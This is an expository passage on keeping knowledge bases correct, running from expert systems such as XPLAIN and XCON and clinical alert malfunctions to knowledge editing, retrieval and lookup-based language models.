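William Swartout, at MIT, worked directly on justifying rules. His subject was digitalis, a heart drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but becomes poisonous at doses not much higher than the useful ones. MIT researchers had already written a program that advised on the dose. An editors' note to Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes the program's performance as excellent, but its explanations were translations of its code. For example, its explanation of how it dealt with high blood calcium was that it set a reduction factor to 0.75, with no mention of why calcium matters.

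In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) sorts their questions into three types. Some were about the method, such as how the program calculated a target dose. Others asked for a justification, such as why it recommended a temporary dose reduction when the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The rest came from confusion about the program's questions, such as whether "stable" kidney function could mean abnormal but steady. A translation of the code can answer only the questions about method.

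Swartout compares the missing knowledge to what a cook doesn't need to know. Someone can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder. Programmers know the reasons while they write the program, but they don't put them into the code. XPLAIN therefore wrote the program itself and kept a record of how it had done so. For the part that reduces the dose, it worked like this:

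1. A domain model holds facts about causes. Extra digitalis, high calcium and low potassium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pace. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm.
2. A separate set of domain principles holds general methods. One of them applies to any drug: if some finding adds to a danger that the drug also causes, and the patient has that finding, reduce the dose.
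3. XPLAIN's program writer searches the model for findings that fit the principle. It gets two matches, high calcium and low potassium, and writes a dose reduction for each.
4. The writer stores the principle, the matching facts and the resulting code together.

When the adviser asked for the patient's potassium level and the physician typed "why?", XPLAIN used this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis pose the same danger, and that the program would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the physician then asked "why?" about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium. In effect, "reduce the dose if calcium is high" was now a derived conclusion with its own support record.

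Building the model also exposed a mistake in the old adviser, which treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as making the heart more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema didn't fit the principle, because its effect did not add to the drug's as those of calcium and potassium did. Swartout went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema makes the kidneys remove digitalis more slowly, so the drug builds up in the body. The old program had been reducing the dose for the wrong reason, which nobody had needed to state before.

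Some of the new adviser's knowledge still had no justification. The causal model explained why high calcium called for a lower dose, but not why the program multiplied the dose by 0.8. XPLAIN got such constants by asking the developer. It also couldn't explain its test of whether two effects add together, although Swartout acknowledges that this is a medical question.

Swartout first planned to write the derivations by hand because he expected automatic programming to be too hard. He came to think that once someone has represented the knowledge well enough to explain a program, generating the program takes little extra work. XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the adviser, but the routines for judging whether the patient had improved and for adjusting later doses remained to be done. He supports the new explanations by comparing sample dialogues, since the 1979 sessions had used the old adviser.

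Swartout and his colleagues at the University of Southern California extended the approach in a framework named Explainable Expert Systems. It kept the recorded derivation and added other separate kinds of knowledge, including the definitions a user needs when confused by a term such as "stable".

### Persuading people and helping them decide

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared the three types of explanation that these projects had separated: a trace of the system's reasoning, a justification of the knowledge behind it, and an account of its strategy. In a laboratory, twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system that offered these explanations. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

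This supports Clancey's and Swartout's view that a trace alone leaves people unsatisfied, although twenty auditors are a small group and auditing differs from medicine. The experiment measured whether people came to accept the system's conclusions, so it did not establish that they made better decisions. Testing that would require including some wrong advice and checking whether justifications help people reject it as well as accept the right advice. Ye and Johnson expect their result to hold in other fields where decisions are very important and hard to check. A persuasive justification for a wrong rule would also be hardest to catch in those fields.

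A justification can be persuasive whether or not it is true. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but the rule still works. F5 has the opposite problem. Penicillins and cephalosporins do share the beta-lactam ring, but this made a poor rule sound reasonable for decades.

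Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, points out that software can also construct a justification afterwards, without regard to how it reached the decision. He compares this to a mathematical proof, which can convince a reader without retracing how the mathematician found the theorem. A reader can check a proof step by step, but a doctor can check a medical justification only if it names its evidence.

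### What a justification of F5 would have contained

Ana's clinic could have stored this record with F5:

```
F5: Penicillins cross-react with cephalosporins
    Evidence:    studies from before 1980, rates of up to 10%
    Mechanism:   both classes contain the beta-lactam ring
    Assumes:     patients react to the ring, and the
                 cephalosporins tested contained no penicillin
    Authority:   US label for cephalexin
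    Reviewed:    date, and name of the specialist
```

Chandrasekaran lists four ways in which a system's builders can come by a piece of knowledge, each of which calls for its own type of justification. F5 had some support of every type, and the supports aged differently:

- **Authority.** A record that cited only the cephalexin label would look current today.
- **Past cases.** The date of the studies is a reason to check them again.
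- **Inference to an explanation.** Cross-reactivity would explain why some patients with penicillin allergies reacted to cephalosporins. Traces of penicillin in the early drugs would explain it too.
- **A deeper model.** The explanation based on the shared ring has given way to one based on the side chain.

With such records, an allergist could ask the software for every statement whose evidence is older than a given year, or for every statement that assumes patients react to the ring. The clinic could also make F5 a conclusion, as XPLAIN did with its dose reductions, by entering the assumptions as facts and adding a rule that derives F5 from them. If a specialist then withdrew "patients react to the ring", the update methods described earlier would remove F5 and every contraindication that depended on it. Someone would still have to read the new research and make that edit, but they would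 not have to remember which rules it affected.

As with tetracycline, the reasons would also help a doctor decide whether to follow or override F5 for an individual patient. A doctor who knows that the side chain matters has little reason to withhold cefazolin from Ana but some reason to hesitate over cephalexin.

Swartout suggested keeping old versions of a program along with the reasons for each change, although XPLAIN didn't do this. A physician returning after a long absence could then learn why the advice had changed. Such a record might have helped in the hospitals that removed the cephalosporin alert, where some doctors may have gone on avoiding the drugs out of habit because the alert's disappearance gave them no reason to reconsider.

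Current formats for clinical rules have fields for much of this information. Arden Syntax, a standard language for writing single medical rules, requires an author, a date and a statement of purpose for each rule, but makes citations optional. In FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, the format for sharing decision rules has optional fields for the date of the last review and supporting documents. CDS Hooks, a standard for showing advice inside a records system, requires each message to name a source but has no field for the date of the evidence. A hospital can therefore fill in every required field and still omit the studies that would show a specialist that a rule is out of date.

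## Keeping a large knowledge base correct over years

A dated record can show a clinic which rule to review, but somebody still has to change that rule without disrupting the others. This is easy with the eleven statements in Ana's program. It was much harder with XCON, the program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its customers' computers, because its staff edited thousands of rules over many years.

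### XCON's 6,200 rules

DEC sold its computers with so many options that most orders were unique, and somebody had to work out which parts each order needed and how they fitted together. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC failed to write a conventional program for this, then called in John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. By 1986 his rule-based program had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

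Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

One reason was that the rules did more than state facts about computers. XCON's language, OPS5, kept the facts about the current order in a shared store called working memory, and its rules could delete and alter those facts as well as add new ones. UT Austin's *OPS-5 Rules* gives a made-up example in XCON's style, which in English comes out roughly like this:

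```
if   the active goal is to assign a power supply to a cabinet, and
     the cabinet's figure for amps is above 5, and
     the cabinet has more than 7 units of space left,
then put power supply PS101 in the cabinet,
     delete the active goal,
     reduce the space left by 7, and
     make "assign a power cord" the active goal
```

Three of the seven lines manage goals, which keep the rules firing in a sensible order. Suppose DEC stops selling PS101 and a programmer deletes the rule. If no other rule sets the goal about the power cord, the cabinets that used to match this rule will have no cord either. MYCIN had a similar problem because some of its strategy was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions.

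Rules can also interfere with each other without sharing a goal or mentioning each other. Suppose a cabinet has 10 units of space, and a second rule adds a 5-unit disk drive whenever more than 4 units are free. Installing the power supply first leaves 3 units, too few for the drive, while installing the drive first leaves 5, too few for the power supply.

The engine determines which of the two fires first. On each cycle, OPS5 finds the rules whose conditions hold and fires one of them. *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Hamburg, describes the usual ways of choosing, such as preferring the rule that uses the newest facts. A programmer who edits a third rule so that it updates the amps figure later can therefore change whether the cabinet gets a drive or a power supply. OPS5 offered two built-in strategies, and programmers could not write their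 own. Ana's R1 and R2, however, only add facts, so a forward engine that runs them until nothing new appears reaches the same conclusions whatever order they fire in.

DEC responded by developing a new language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit", after XCON's original name, R1), and rewriting XCON in it. RIME divided the task into smaller problems and required programmers to sort the rules for each problem by role. Some rules proposed a next step, others rejected or chose between the proposals, and others carried out the chosen step. Programmers could then see what a rule was for, and the order of firing depended less on which facts were new. Soloway and colleagues assessed XCON-in-RIME while DEC was still writing it, so they evaluated its potential for easier maintenance and had no years of edits to compare with XCON's.

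Other researchers diagnosed the problem similarly but proposed different remedies. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, argue that maintenance is difficult because rules rarely specify the function they perform, and suggest separating that function from the details of how to carry it out. Jacob and Froscher (1990), in *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems*, describe an algorithm that divides rules into groups, so that maintainers can concentrate on the facts that pass between groups. In Ana's program, R1 and R2 could form one group and R3 another. Only the conclusion "contraindicated" passes between them, so someone editing R3 would not need to know how R1 infers an allergy. Raj and Vargas (1993), in *Developing maintainable expert systems using case-based reasoning*, trace the difficulty to the rule-based approach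 itself, including its separation of control from the rest of the knowledge. They propose storing past cases and adapting the closest one to each new problem.

### Bottaci's test of the claim

Many builders of expert systems had claimed that rules were convenient to change. In a doctoral thesis at Brunel University, *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Bottaci (1985) examined that claim by changing programs and seeing what else had to change. One example was a small program that found routes between towns, written in three versions. The first used rules that were awkward to modify. The second also used rules but organised the knowledge differently, and it could accept a new road conveniently. The third kept the second's organisation but replaced the rules with frames, which are records with named slots, and it was just as convenient to modify.

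A knowledge base might contain a rule that a traveller in town B who wants to reach D should take the road to C. If someone builds a road from B to E, every rule of this kind may now be wrong, and an editor has to check them all. If the knowledge base instead lists which towns each road joins, and a general rule works out the route, the editor only has to add one fact.

Bottaci concluded that rules are extensible only if the knowledge in them is suitably organised, and that other formats organised this way are extensible too. Keeping statements separate from the engine is therefore not enough. Ana's clinic could have written "if a patient is allergic to penicillins, cephalexin is contraindicated", plus a similar rule for every other cephalosporin. The rules would be explicit and the engine would contain no medicine, but a clinic with 20 cephalosporins would have to find and delete 20 rules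 to do what deleting F5 does now.

The thesis also compared two real programs with their successors, PUFF with CENTAUR and MYCIN with NEOMYCIN, by considering how the same new knowledge would be added to each. It found that even a well-organised knowledge base can be hard to modify in practice if its representation obscures that organisation. This agrees with Clancey's experience with MYCIN.

### Checking rules against each other

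Software can find some faults by comparing rules, before any patient or customer is affected. The Stanford group wrote an early program of this kind in the early 1980s for ONCOCIN, its adviser on cancer treatment. It looked for conflicting, redundant, subsumed and missing rules. Suppose Ana's clinic has added two rules to R2, which makes a drug contraindicated for anyone allergic to its class:

- R5: If a patient is allergic to a class, and a drug belongs to that class, and the patient's reaction was severe, then the drug is contraindicated for the patient.
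- R6: If a patient has taken a drug without a reaction since the allergy was recorded, then the drug is not contraindicated for the patient.

The checker lists the questions that the conditions depend on. For a given patient and drug there are three: whether the patient is allergic to the drug's class, whether the reaction was severe, and whether the patient has since taken the drug safely. Each has two answers, which makes eight combinations. The checker then works out which rules apply to each combination:

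- **Subsumed.** R2 applies to the four combinations with an allergy. R5 applies to two of the same four and reaches the same conclusion, so it has no effect. Somebody probably added R5 to limit the restriction to severe reactions and forgot to delete R2.
- **Conflicting.** R2 and R6 both apply to the two combinations in which an allergic patient has since taken the drug safely, and they reach opposite conclusions.
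- **Missing.** No rule applies to the two combinations with no allergy and no safe use.
- **Redundant.** If another editor enters R2 again in different words, the two versions apply to the same four combinations and reach the same conclusion.

A person still has to judge the results. The gap here is deliberate, because R3 offers any drug that has nothing against it. One of the two uncovered combinations, a severe reaction in a patient without an allergy, can't occur. A duplicate rule does no harm in Ana's program until someone edits one copy and not the other. In MYCIN it would have distorted the advice immediately, because two copies of a rule with a certainty of 0.4 would have given a combined certainty of 0.64.

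The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no question, so twenty questions give more than a million. The ONCOCIN checker limited this number by checking one group of related rules at a time. The rule engine Drools now offers a similar analysis for rules written as tables, and reports gaps and overlaps.

None of these checks would find fault with F5, because an outdated statement can be consistent with the rest. To test whether statements are true, software must compare them with something outside the rules. In the review *Knowledge maintenance*, Menzies (1999) describes QMOD/HT4, a program that uses observations to settle contradictions. In one example, two experts disagree about whether higher foreign sales raise or lower a company's profits. The observations are that foreign sales rose and domestic sales fell, and that afterwards investor confidence and wage restraint increased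 and inflation dropped. The program searches for chains of cause and effect that lead from the sales to the three results. It can explain all three if it assumes that profits rose, but only two if it assumes that they fell. The same method found previously unnoticed errors in published theories about how nerves affect glands, using the data published in support of those theories.

### Alerts that went silent in Boston

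The rules in hospital software can also go wrong when nobody edits them. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often damages the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore had an alert that recommended a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a test in the past year. In February 2013 Adam Wright, who studies medical software, was demonstrating this alert when it failed to appear for several test patients. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, explain what had happened:

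1. In November 2009, the records system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which still looked for code 40.
2. Patients who were already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so the alert continued to work for them.
3. Patients who started the drug later had code 7099, and the rule never matched them. They would not have triggered the alert in their first year anyway, so for a year nothing looked different.
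4. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as old patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started.

The hospital fixed the rule the day after the demonstration. The researchers estimated from alert counts before and after the fault that 9,774 alerts had failed to appear. Fewer patients were involved, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The researchers did not measure harm, but figures from elsewhere suggest why the alert mattered. In *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*, 17.3% of 1,306 patients who had started long-term amiodarone had no thyroid test on record in the next 18 months. About a quarter of those tested developed a thyroid disorder.

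The same fault could make Ana's program dangerous. If the pharmacy gives amoxicillin a new code and F3 still has the old one, the engine can no longer tell that amoxicillin is a penicillin. R2 doesn't match, so R3 offers the drug to Ana. The knowledge base hasn't changed, but F3 now refers to a code that is no longer in use.

Wright's group then plotted the daily number of firings for all 201 of the hospital's active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days, during which an estimated 176,708 alerts failed to appear. Backup tapes showed that the rule had gained two conditions with no values filled in, one about the child's sex and one about smoking. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never fire. The staff were supposed to log every edit by hand, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. The researchers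 suspect that someone had meant to edit a different rule.

Two other faults in Boston produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with reminders about mammograms and cholesterol tests. The other fault involved an alert that recommended aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who were not already taking one. The alert relied on a separate service to identify these drugs, and after a server restart that service began to return none. The alert then fired for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin, because the rule, like R3, treated a missing answer as a "no".

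### A nasal spray that looked like a smoking treatment

A list can also become wrong because the world has changed. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes one healthcare organisation's alert for smokers who were not receiving any treatment to help them stop. The alert recognised treatments by their ingredients, including varenicline, which smokers take as a tablet. In 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The drug database automatically added the spray to the list of treatments, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it for their eyes. One of the researchers thought to check the list after happening to see an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

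The statement that varenicline treats smoking had been adequate while every varenicline product was a tablet. The same researchers describe eight other faults involving how a patient takes a drug. At several organisations, eye drops containing timolol, a beta-blocker, suppressed alerts recommending beta-blockers for heart patients. A study's tool for recruiting people with high blood pressure selected patients who were using minoxidil for hair loss.

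Distinguishing between products can also be a mistake. One organisation's software did not warn about duplicate drugs if the patient took them in different ways. This was sensible for a shampoo and a tablet, but it also suppressed the warning for patients getting two blood thinners, one by mouth and one by injection. The researchers recommend choosing this setting for each drug rather than for the whole system.

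### How common such faults are, and where they come from

Wright and Hickman's group also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven (93%) reported at least one malfunction in their decision support, and 19 reported at least one a year. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The researchers recruited them through a professional mailing list. People who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so the percentage for all hospitals could be lower.

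For a later classification, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 American healthcare organisations. They distinguish ten causes, which fall into four broader groups:

| Where the fault arose | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, writing or managing the rules | 31 | An analyst enters an age limit of 10 instead of 16 |
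| Codes, values or services that the rules rely on | 20 | A new brand of a drug is missing from a rule's list |
| The records software | 10 | A bug scrambles diagnosis codes when staff import a rule |
| Moving rules from a test system to the live one | 7 | Staff copy a rule but not the list of drugs it uses |

So more than half the faults came from outside the rules. One case in the first group shows a drawback of using one statement for several purposes, which Brachman and Levesque count as an advantage. Several rules shared a list of codes for coronary artery disease. An engineer corrected the list for one rule without knowing that another used it, and the other rule broke.

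### A maintenance routine

Wright's group and its collaborators recommend most of the steps in the following routine. In *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*, Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018) used their classification of faults to identify good practice for building, testing and maintaining alerts.

1. Keep a set of test cases with the right answers, and rerun all of them after every edit and every software upgrade. Someone other than the editor should do this.
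2. Record every edit automatically, with the old version of the rule.
3. Count how often each rule fires each day, and investigate sudden jumps, drops and silences.
4. Read the comments that doctors type when they override an alert.
5. When a code, drug or laboratory test changes, find every rule and list that mentions it before the change takes effect.

The 68 cases give some idea of which steps catch real faults:

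| How the fault came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| A user reported it | 37 |
| Records of how often alerts fired | 17 |
| Override comments | 5 |
| Testing | 5 |
| Tracking the use of the codes in a rule | 2 |
| By chance, during a demonstration or work on another fault | 2 |

These numbers aren't a fair ranking. The researchers mostly left out faults that testing had caught before a rule went live, so the table greatly understates the value of testing. They also looked for faults in the firing records of four organisations but had override comments from only one.

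**Test cases** would have caught the lead alert's failure, since a two-year-old with no lead test would no longer have triggered it. At the time, the hospital tested only the rule an editor had meant to change. But test cases need upkeep too. A test using a stored patient whose record listed amiodarone under code 40 would have passed every time, while the amiodarone alert was not firing for real patients. To catch this kind of failure, the test has to start with a new prescription in the live system, written as a doctor would write it. Menzies calls the general difficulty the recursive maintenance problem, because whatever people use to maintain a knowledge base needs maintenance itself.

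Monitoring how often each alert fires is the best way to find one that has gone silent. Users rarely report silent alerts because nothing appears on the screen. At one hospital, an outside service that judged whether scans were appropriate stopped sending results for four days. Nobody complained, but automatic monitoring detected that an alert had dropped from more than 1,000 firings a day to none. Gradual declines, such as the one in the amiodarone alert, are harder to spot. And 37 of the 68 faults had been there since the rule went live, so no change in the firing rate could have revealed them.

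A change in firing rate doesn't always mean that a rule is broken. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of the eleven, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions, began firing much more often in April 2023. The technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with people who saw the alert pointed to several causes, including the clinic's decision to end universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

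Override comments are more useful than override rates because they often give the reason for the override. Doctors who saw a reminder to monitor cyclosporine levels typed comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital limited the alert to forms of the drug that enter the bloodstream. Comments revealed three of the nine faults in the 2022 collection. They can't reveal an alert that fails to appear, because doctors can only override alerts they see.

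Reviewing code changes is the only step that could have stopped the amiodarone and varenicline faults before they affected a patient. The people who maintain the codes, often in the pharmacy or laboratory, have to tell the people who maintain the rules when a code changes. Software can help by listing every rule that uses a given code. The 2022 paper suggests an automated job that notifies the maintainers when a new drug enters the database and flags new forms of existing drugs. It also suggests searching for lists that contain both a swallowed or injected form of a drug and a form that acts only locally, since such lists are often wrong.

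Programs that reason from legislation must be updated when governments amend or repeal it, which happens at unpredictable times. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) say in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* that the resulting maintenance problems had limited the use of such programs.

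## Separating knowledge from inference in language models

Every repair described so far starts with a rule or a list that somebody can read. A language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text, has no such list because all its knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that are set during training. If a model warns a doctor against cephalexin for Ana, an allergist has no entry like F5 to find and delete.

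During training, every wrong prediction shifts the weights a little. A sentence about cephalosporins and a sentence about French verbs shift many of the same weights, so each weight contributes to many facts and each fact depends on many weights. The same weights also serve the function of R1 and R2, because the model has to get from "allergic to penicillins" to "avoid cephalexin" somehow. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that a model learns a fact poorly if the fact appears fewer than a few hundred times in its training data. This probably favours old errors such as the 10% figure for cross-reactions, which has had decades to spread through textbooks and drug labels, much longer than the research on side chains.

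There are four main ways to correct such a model, and they differ in what a person can change and check:

| Way of correcting | Add or correct a fact | Remove a fact | Trace an answer to a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the weights | Yes, but related answers may not change | No reliable way | No |
| Supply text with the question | Yes, if the model goes by the text | From the text, but not from the weights | To a passage, which the model may not have used |
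| Train the model to look facts up | Yes, by editing an entry | Mostly, if no similar entry remains | To a recorded lookup |
| Leave the conclusions to a logic engine | Yes, for facts and rules | Yes | To facts and rules, if the translation is right |

### Editing the weights

Researchers call the first way knowledge editing. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, explain the usual method with the example of changing Alex's employer from Lab M to Lab N. A model processes text in a stack of layers. In one of them, a matrix of weights W turns a list of numbers k, which represents the text at a given point, into an output v = Wk. The editing program works in three steps:

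1. It picks a layer and a position in the question, usually the last word of the subject ("Alex").
2. It leaves the weights alone but adds a correction δ to v, and adjusts δ until the model answers "Lab N". The target output is then v* = v + δ.
3. It computes a change ΔW to the matrix so that (W + ΔW)k ≈ v*. The new weights now produce the target without δ.

An edit about Alex can also slightly change how the model handles other text. For any other text, with numbers k′, the edit shifts the output of the same matrix by ΔWk′, so the output stays the same only if that product is zero.

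Researchers therefore score an edit on the question itself, on rewordings of it, and on unrelated facts that should stay as they were. Cai and colleagues report these percentages for CounterFact, a standard set of test edits:

| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Further training on the new facts | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
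| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

EngramEdit, their own method, works only on models that look up short word sequences in a large table of learned vectors (lists of numbers) and feed the results into the network, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It changes only this table. This is difficult because the table is indexed by word sequences, not facts. Editing the entry for "of Alex" affects every sentence containing those words, and a reworded question may use entries that nobody has edited.

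The method therefore has the model write several versions of each question and finds one correction δ that works for all of them. It then chooses all the table updates together, by minimising

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Here A records which version of a question uses which table entry, B holds the correction needed for each version, and U holds the updates uⱼ to the entries. The first term favors updates that produce these corrections. The second keeps the updates small, with a larger penalty λⱼ for short or common word sequences, which appear in many unrelated sentences.

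This resembles a knowledge base in that the edits do not change the rest of the network. But someone who looked in the table for facts about cephalexin would see only numbers, and a single corrected fact is spread over many entries.

### Whether an edit reaches what follows from it

When someone deletes F5 from Ana's program, the engine also withdraws the contraindication that depended on it. A weight edit changes a language model's answer to one question, but the model's other answers may not change to match. Tests of this ask multi-step questions, such as which city Alex's employer has its offices in. Cai and colleagues report that EngramEdit got nearly three times as many questions right as the best rival method on MQuAKE, a set of such questions, when the model wrote out its reasoning. Writing out the steps probably helps because the model can first recall the edited fact and then use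 it like any other text in its context.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, automatically generate questions about facts that follow from an edited fact. Their software extracts rules from a large collection of facts and has a language model write questions that require those rules. In one example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the question is about her husband's nationality. They report a performance gap of up to 24 percentage points between edited facts and facts that follow from them.

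This is weak evidence. The researchers edited only versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the scores were very low throughout. The 24-point gap comes from a model that scored 24.6 out of 100 on the facts it had just been taught and 0.5 on the consequences. Another editing method scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the consequences, which would be odd if the questions depended on the edits. One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, which a model could know without any edit. The Hobson rule is also only a tendency, since spouses can have different nationalities, so a model that left her husband British might be right.

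A more troubling result concerns the edited facts themselves. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, applied three recent editing methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with about eight billion weights, and compared ways of checking the result:

- In a common test, the software feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer while it is answering. The three methods scored between 90% and 96%.
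- When the model had to produce the whole answer itself, they scored between 59% and 78%.
- When the model had to choose between the old answer and the new one, it picked the new one much less often than the other tests would suggest.

In one of their examples, the edited model gave the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked, but chose the old one, "New Gods", from a list. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. Part of the gap may come from the difference between answering a question and choosing from a list, although they did check the effect of the order and wording of the options. They also found that repeated edits left traces that made it harder to return the model to an earlier state. In Ana's program, deleting F5 and entering it again restores exactly the old behaviour.

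This kind of editing also doesn't offer a way to remove a fact. Each edit replaces the old answer with a new one, so an allergist could make the model answer "no" to a question about cross-reaction but could not leave it without an answer. Other methods train a model to forget facts, but Zhao and colleagues compared several and found that they either failed to remove the facts or damaged the model's other abilities.

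### Supplying text with the question

The second way, called retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the weights unchanged. A search program finds passages relevant to a question in a collection of documents and gives them to the model together with the question. People can add a fact by adding a document, or correct one by replacing a document.

Supplying a language model with passages works well for facts that it never learned. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known subjects. It answered 13.7% of them correctly from its weights alone and 63.1% when the software supplied passages.

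Corrections are harder, because the old fact is still in the weights and now conflicts with the passage. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six leading models of the time on more than 1,200 questions, on subjects that included drug dosages, using supporting documents altered to give wrong answers. When a model could answer correctly without the document, it still adopted the document's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. Models were less likely to do this when the altered answer was further from the truth, and more likely when they had been less confident in their own answer.

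A clinic that gives its allergy program a new guideline will usually get the new answer. But the model is least likely to follow the guideline where it differs most from what the model learned, which is also where a correction matters most. A model that follows documents will also follow a wrong one. When Gu and colleagues gave their edited models passages arguing for a third, false answer, the passages easily overrode the edits.

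Removing a fact from the documents doesn't work if the model also learned it in training. A clinic can delete every document that mentions the 10% figure, and the model can still produce it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain whose customer-service program should not be able to answer questions about prescription medicine. Leaving medicine out of the documents won't stop the program from answering them.

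The passages are also a poor record of why the model gave its answer. A model can cite the guideline it was given, but one page of a guideline contains dozens of statements, and the citation doesn't show which of them produced the answer. It also doesn't show whether the answer came from the model's weights and only agrees with the page.

### Training the model to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues, at Cornell University, tried to keep the facts out of the weights in the first place. They call the result a limited memory language model. It learns language in the usual way but looks up names, dates and similar facts in a database:

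1. **Mark the facts.** GPT-4o, a large commercial model, went through 1,000 documents and marked each fact as a thing, a relation and a value, for instance Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769. The researchers discarded the worst tenth of these annotations and trained a smaller model on the rest, which then marked all of a Wikipedia collection of about three billion words and word fragments.
2. **Fill the database.** The marked facts, 54.6 million of them, became its entries.
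3. **Rewrite the training text.** Each fact now appears in the text as a lookup, followed by the original wording.
4. **Train without the values.** The model learns to predict this text, but the looked-up values don't count.
5. **Answer.** When the trained model writes a lookup, software finds the database entry closest in meaning, inserts its value, and lets the model continue. If no entry is similar enough, the lookup fails.

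After the third step, a sentence looks roughly like this:

```
before:   Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769.
after:    Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date
          → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.
```

The fourth step separates the facts from the weights. Ordinary training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ) over all the words xₜ of the text, where p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to xₜ after the words before it. Zhao and colleagues multiply each term by mₜ, which is 0 for the words of a looked-up value and 1 for everything else. Training therefore rewards the model for learning when to write a lookup and what to ask for, but not for memorising the date inside the brackets. The second mention of the date is included in the sum, but by then the model only has to copy it.

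This database could store F3 as "amoxicillin, drug class, penicillin", but it could not store R1 and R2, because they apply to any patient and any drug. The model would still have to use its weights to draw the conclusion about Ana, and nobody can read or correct the reasoning there. Limited memory models separate only facts from the rest of the system, while Ana's program separates both facts and rules from a general engine.

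A small model was much more accurate when it looked things up. The table shows the percentage of claims in the biographies a model wrote that a trusted source supported, of factual statements it completed correctly (T-REx), and of PopQA questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Number of weights | Biographies | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
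| Limited memory model | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Limited memory model, database off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 | not given |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The limited memory model came close to a model with 18 times as many weights on the first two tests and beat it on the third. It also did as well as the ordinary small model on tests of general language understanding. It was still a weak model, with about two-thirds of the claims in its biographies unsupported. The separation was also incomplete, since the model could complete more than a third of the T-REx statements without its database (third row). The wording may make some of those statements easy to guess, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

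They tested forgetting on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The aim is to make the model forget 5% of this material and behave like one that never saw it. They deleted the matching database entries, which left the other entries unchanged, and did no further training. A statistical test found no significant difference between the result and a model trained without those authors (p > 0.05), though this does not show that the two are equivalent. The model's other abilities did not suffer, whereas the strongest rival method, which changes the weights, reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

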